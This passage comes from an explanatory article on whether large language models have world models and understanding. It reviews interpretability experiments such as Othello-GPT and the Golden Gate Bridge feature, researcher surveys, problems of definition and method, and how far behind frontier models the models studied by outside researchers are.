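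The ICML paper argues instead that a system can be competent about the world without having states directed at it, at least where that competence consists in understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a kind of understanding that might fit this view. It consists in seeing connections, for example when a model treats many descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge as descriptions of one thing. Beckmann and Queloz think researchers should study how language models' unfamiliar form of understanding works and stop asking the yes-or-no question of whether they understand.

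### What experiments can settle

Experiments can show whether a state carries information and whether later layers use it. They can also show whether a model's states match the world or the text when the two differ, as in Williams's test with capitals.

A similar experiment could examine fine-tuning. Raters could apply a false rule, such as "the largest city is always the capital", when judging answers about half of the world's countries. Researchers could then fine-tune a model on those judgments and examine its internal states for the other half. If the states changed from the capital to the largest city, they would reflect the raters' rule. If they still corresponded to the true capitals, the raters' beliefs could not explain them.

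If the state for Australia did change to Sydney, a supporter of the ICML paper could say that it now correctly represents what the raters believe, while Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that it misrepresents the capital. Both would expect the same activations and answers. They would disagree about whether the state represents the actual capital or the raters' beliefs about it, and further measurements of the network would not settle that.

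Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that no internal organisation, however complex, has content without the right history. If a computer fault happened to produce an exact copy of a trained network's weights, the copy would give the same outputs and respond in the same way to every edit, but on their theory its states would represent nothing. If content comes from use instead, the states would acquire content once people started using the copy. No experiment on the copy could favour either theory.

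Researchers can still compare theories of content by how much they help to explain. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory for neural networks should separate content from mere correlation, account for errors, and help predict the effects of interventions. They add that the content may not match human concepts. In a mild example of this, researchers started with the wrong concepts for Othello-GPT, which encodes the board in terms of "mine" and "yours". With the right labels, the hypothesis that the network represents the board predicted which moves would become more probable after an edit. The hypothesis that it represents co-occurrence statistics makes no such prediction until someone specifies which statistics.

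## Why the research is regarded as immature

Theories of content need reliable experimental results to explain, but reviews of the field suggest that few results about meaning are settled yet. Pavlick (2021) reviewed experiments on ELMo, BERT, GPT-3 and similar networks in *Semantic Structure in Deep Learning*, and concluded that linguistic analysis of these networks "has only just begun and has yet to yield theoretical insight".

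### Published assessments

Pavlick judged the evidence about word meanings more positive than negative, and the evidence about everyday and encyclopedic knowledge mostly positive. The evidence on composition, how the meanings of words combine into the meaning of a sentence, was mostly negative. For example, when researchers asked BERT to complete "a robin is a", it always ranked "bird" above unrelated words such as "tree", but it also readily produced "bird" after "a robin is not a".

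She did not take such failures as proof that the representations were bad. A network first turns text into representations and then turns those into behaviour, and a wrong answer can come from either stage. She thought researchers didn't yet understand how the two stages relate. Later experiments on grids and random walks, in which models encoded a layout but failed to use it, suggest that she was right to separate them. But she wrote before Othello-GPT and most of the other interventions on world states, so she couldn't take into account the strongest evidence available now.

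A July 2026 survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models*, is more positive but still cautious. It concludes that language models reuse some internal mechanisms across grammatical tasks, and that these mechanisms remain "only partially understood". It also warns that its summary may exaggerate the findings, because researchers often isolate a mechanism with toy tasks or sentences built from templates. An intervention may also activate a pathway that the model does not normally use, and the survey says that researchers cannot yet tell such pathways from the real mechanism. The survey has not been peer reviewed, and it covers grammar and matters such as who did what to whom, so it provides little evidence about world states.

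Beckmann and Queloz come closest to disputing these assessments. They argue that research on network internals already provides "powerful indicators" that language models develop forms of understanding. One of their examples is a direction that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge even when someone asked about the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

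This is good evidence that the model has a concept of the bridge and uses it. It is weaker evidence that the model tracks world states, because a model could have the concept without tracking, say, whether the bridge is closed in a story. Beckmann and Queloz also call the field young and say its theories are often working hypotheses, so they disagree with the more cautious reviewers mainly about how much the existing findings justify.

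### The 2022 survey of researchers

The near-even split that Melanie Mitchell reports in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of language by computer. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked them whether some model trained only on text, "given enough data and computational resources", could understand language in a non-trivial sense. They analysed the answers of 327 people who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. Respondents had predicted 49% on average, so they knew the question was controversial.

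Agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from images or other data. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding. Some respondents must therefore believe that a model could learn to understand language from text but no written test could show it.

The 51% figure is a less reliable guide to the field's views than it seems. Only about 5% of those eligible responded, and 58% of respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. Respondents in the United States agreed more often (61%). If they had made up 35% of the sample and each group had answered the same way, overall agreement would have been about 45%. The question was also about what some model could do, so a respondent could agree and still think that no existing model understood anything. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand"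 undefined.

The survey took place several months before ChatGPT's release, and opinions may have changed since. A later survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), found that 29% of 303 researchers considered current language systems intelligent. The question was different and the respondents included neuroscientists and cognitive scientists, so this result doesn't show that opinion has turned against the models.

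### Syntax and semantics compared

The syntax figures below come mainly from the review by Graichen and colleagues.

| | Syntax | World states and related semantics |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed target | Largely, for standard categories such as agreement and parse trees | No |
| Source of correct labels | Annotators or automatic parsers, working from the sentence alone | Game rules, simulators, maps or the experimenters' own templates; usually nothing for ordinary text |
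| Shared benchmark | BLiMP | None for internal representations; a few for behaviour, such as the boxes test |
| Number of studies | 337 articles up to July 2025 | No known figure |
| Share with interventions | 19% | No known figure |
| Range of models | BERT and its variants account for 58% of results | No known figure; mostly small purpose-built networks and open models |
| Systematic review | Yes | None known |

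Graichen and colleagues found that about four fifths of the syntax studies they reviewed only observe the models, and only 29 of the 337 articles used the BLiMP benchmark. They also found that researchers define "syntactic knowledge" in different ways. When they sorted the studies of internal mechanisms by method and phenomenon, the groups were too small and varied to combine, so the review had to rely on each study's own conclusions. Agarwal and colleagues showed that finding a parse tree with a probe reveals little about a model's grammar.

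Semantic research may even use interventions more often than syntactic research does. Many of the best-known experiments on world states include one, such as editing the discs in Othello-GPT or exchanging the countries of Alice and Bob. However, well-known papers are not a representative sample, and nobody seems to have counted the rest. The count of syntax studies at least shows where the evidence is thin, for example in languages other than English.

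### Definitions and missing records

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (April 2026) describes the debate over whether language models have world models as still central to language research. Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Li and colleagues, who proposed the formal definition given in the first section, recall heated conversations in which "it's not clear what people are actually arguing about".

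Researchers use "world model" in different senses. Developers of software that generates a playable video game may call the whole network a world model because it produces the next image after each of the player's moves. Li and colleagues point out that such a network doesn't necessarily contain a world model under their definition, which requires a simple function that reads the state of the game from the activations. Llama-2's map of cities might satisfy their basic definition, but it involves no actions. *World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that go by this name, proposes reserving "predictive world model" for systems that forecast how actions change a situation, which would exclude a static map.

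That survey and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, both report that the term "world model" still has no agreed definition. Researchers can therefore agree on every measurement of a network and still disagree about whether it has one.

Researchers with a better definition would still need the facts to apply it. Li and colleagues give the example of a "sentiment neuron", which they say models what the writer of a review felt. Checking this would require a record of the writers' feelings, but the available labels come from people who judge the reviews. Suppose a company pays someone to praise a kettle that he hates. The labeller marks the review as favourable and the neuron's activation matches that label, so the test counts this as a success, although neither matches what the writer felt.

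Most text comes with no independent record of the situation it describes, so researchers tend to study artificial worlds or a few recorded facts about the real world, such as the coordinates of cities.

### Small networks built for the purpose

This need for a known world helps explain why researchers still train small networks on games. *MetaOthello*, from February 2026, applied the board edits from earlier Othello studies to networks trained on several variants of the game. Directions from a probe trained on one variant edited boards in another almost as well as that variant's own directions, even when the two sets were only moderately similar. This is useful evidence that one representation can serve several sets of rules, but the networks were still trained only on variants of Othello.

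It isn't clear which way such experiments mislead. The July 2026 survey cautions that simple settings may make mechanisms look tidier and more important than they are in ordinary language. Pavlick has the opposite worry, that a small network's failure may be weak evidence about a large pretrained model. She notes that networks trained from scratch on an artificial task lack pretrained models' general exposure to language, which seems to help models generalise.

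### Results that change with the test

Pavlick describes a case in which small changes to the test reversed the conclusion. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues trained probes to pick the largest number in a list from the vectors for its numerals. The probes did well, often better with older fixed word vectors than with BERT, which suggested that the vectors encode how large a number is. Other researchers then varied the design:

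| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Find the largest number, using numerals such as "53" | Probes succeed |
| Compare values, using words such as "two" and numbers above 100 | No evidence that the vectors support the comparison |
| Decide which of two numbers is closer to a third | Vectors separate "three" from "one thousand" but not "three" from "four" |

The results are compatible if the vectors encode rough size within a familiar range, but a reader of the first study alone would have drawn a stronger conclusion. Later analyses have also changed conclusions about world states. Relabelling Othello discs as "mine" and "yours" showed that a board representation that had seemed nonlinear was linear, and a new analysis of the taxi network found that it had an accurate map despite producing illegal turns.

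Some researchers now run more than one test on the same model. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) examined language models fine-tuned to write plans. It used linear probes to read the state of the world from the models' activations, and separately checked whether their output probabilities distinguished valid actions from invalid ones. The paper points out that the models were fine-tuned only on valid plans, so a low score on the second test might reflect unfamiliarity with prompts containing invalid actions instead of a poor model of the world.

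Interventions can also be ambiguous. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) studies *belief states*, which record how probable each possible hidden state is, given the text so far. Suppose someone tosses one of three coins, which land heads 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. Here are two belief states that a network might have:

| Belief about the coin | Chance of heads on the next toss | Chance on the toss after that, if the next is heads |
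|---|---|---|
| Certainly the 50% coin | 50% | 50% |
| Equally likely to be the 90% or the 10% coin | 50% | 82% |

Most changes to a belief also change the prediction for the next toss. If a researcher edits the belief and the output changes, the edit may have worked only by altering a stored prediction. Moving from the first row to the second avoids this problem because it changes the belief but not the next prediction. The paper reports that edits of this kind in language models had a distinctive effect on the models' representations. Many earlier interventions on world states lack such a control.

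### Few close replications

When researchers return to a question, they often change several things at once. Pavlick gives the example of verbs such as "spray", which allow both "she will spray the wall with paint" and "she will spray paint onto the wall". Thrush and colleagues tested BERT on invented verbs. After seeing a verb in one of these patterns, the model generally gave higher probability to its correct use in the other pattern. Kann and colleagues had earlier found performance no better than chance for several classes of verb, but they used a different task and a less standard network, so neither result confirms or refutes the other.

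The Othello edits are unusual in that several groups have reproduced them on different networks. Nobody appears to have counted how often researchers repeat experiments on general language models. Incomplete reporting makes it harder to compare studies, even for syntax. Graichen and colleagues collected BLiMP scores from 25 papers, and only 11 of those papers gave results for each grammatical category.

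### How far the studied models lag behind

Most of the models whose activations researchers examined in 2025 and 2026 are much older than the leading models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in September 2026. A typical recent study, *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), made causal interventions on six open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives the age of the models in that study and several others.

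| Study | Models examined internally | Released | Age in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barenholtz (2026) | Llama-2-7B | July 2023 | Over 3 years |
| Tang and colleagues (2026) | CodeLlama-13B | August 2023 | Over 3 years |
| Prakash and colleagues (2025) | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | April 2024 | 2½ years |
| *Emergent Structured Representations* | Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 | April to September 2024 | 2 to 2½ years |
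| Lepori and colleagues (2026) | OLMo-2, Gemma 3 | November 2024 to March 2025 | 1½ to 2 years |
| Matsutani and colleagues (2026) | Qwen3 | April 2025 | 1½ years |
| Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) | Claude Sonnet, Opus and Haiku 4.5 | September to November 2025 | About 1 year |

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to use an old model. Barenholtz chose Llama-2 to compare word vectors with Gurnee and Tegmark's results. Pythia, which dates from 2023, remains useful because its developers published its training text and many intermediate versions, so researchers can check what it was trained on and when a representation appeared.

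Findings from older models may not apply to current ones. Lepori and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that even the best models could not reliably use a layout inferred from a prompt. By September, GPT-6.1-Terra could do so after enough demonstrations.

Current commercial models also differ in their training. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026), a study of relations between word meanings, suggests that training on images and human preferences may overcome some of the weaknesses it found, but it does not cover large proprietary models. According to Pavlick, nobody had run the controlled experiments needed to tell whether large models represent meaning fundamentally differently from small ones. The more recent studies include larger models, but they rarely vary size while keeping the training text and method the same.

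Closed weights explain only part of the delay, because companies continue to release open models. Model size is another obstacle. According to the July 2026 survey, nobody has yet shown that current methods for tracing mechanisms are practical on the largest models. Acevedo and colleagues analysed the activations of DeepSeek-V3, which is very large, but they did not perform a causal intervention.

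### What closed weights prevent

Outside researchers can test a closed model by changing its prompt and comparing its answers. With this method, Matsutani and colleagues showed that GPT-6.1-Terra used the order of the words in a walk, but they could not show whether its activations contained a map of the layout. The model might have used such a map, or it might have looked up neighbouring words one pair at a time.

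Without access to a model's weights, outside researchers also cannot run several of the controls that make a probe's result meaningful. They cannot train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights, or follow a representation through earlier stages of training. If the company keeps the training text secret too, they cannot count how often "Marseille" appeared near "Mediterranean", or check whether the text included the test.

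Companies can run these experiments on their own models, and some publish the results, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge experiment and when it swapped Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Other researchers can try the same methods on open models, as some have begun to do with the Jacobian lens. But their results would neither confirm nor refute a published result about Claude, because an open model may represent the same fact differently.
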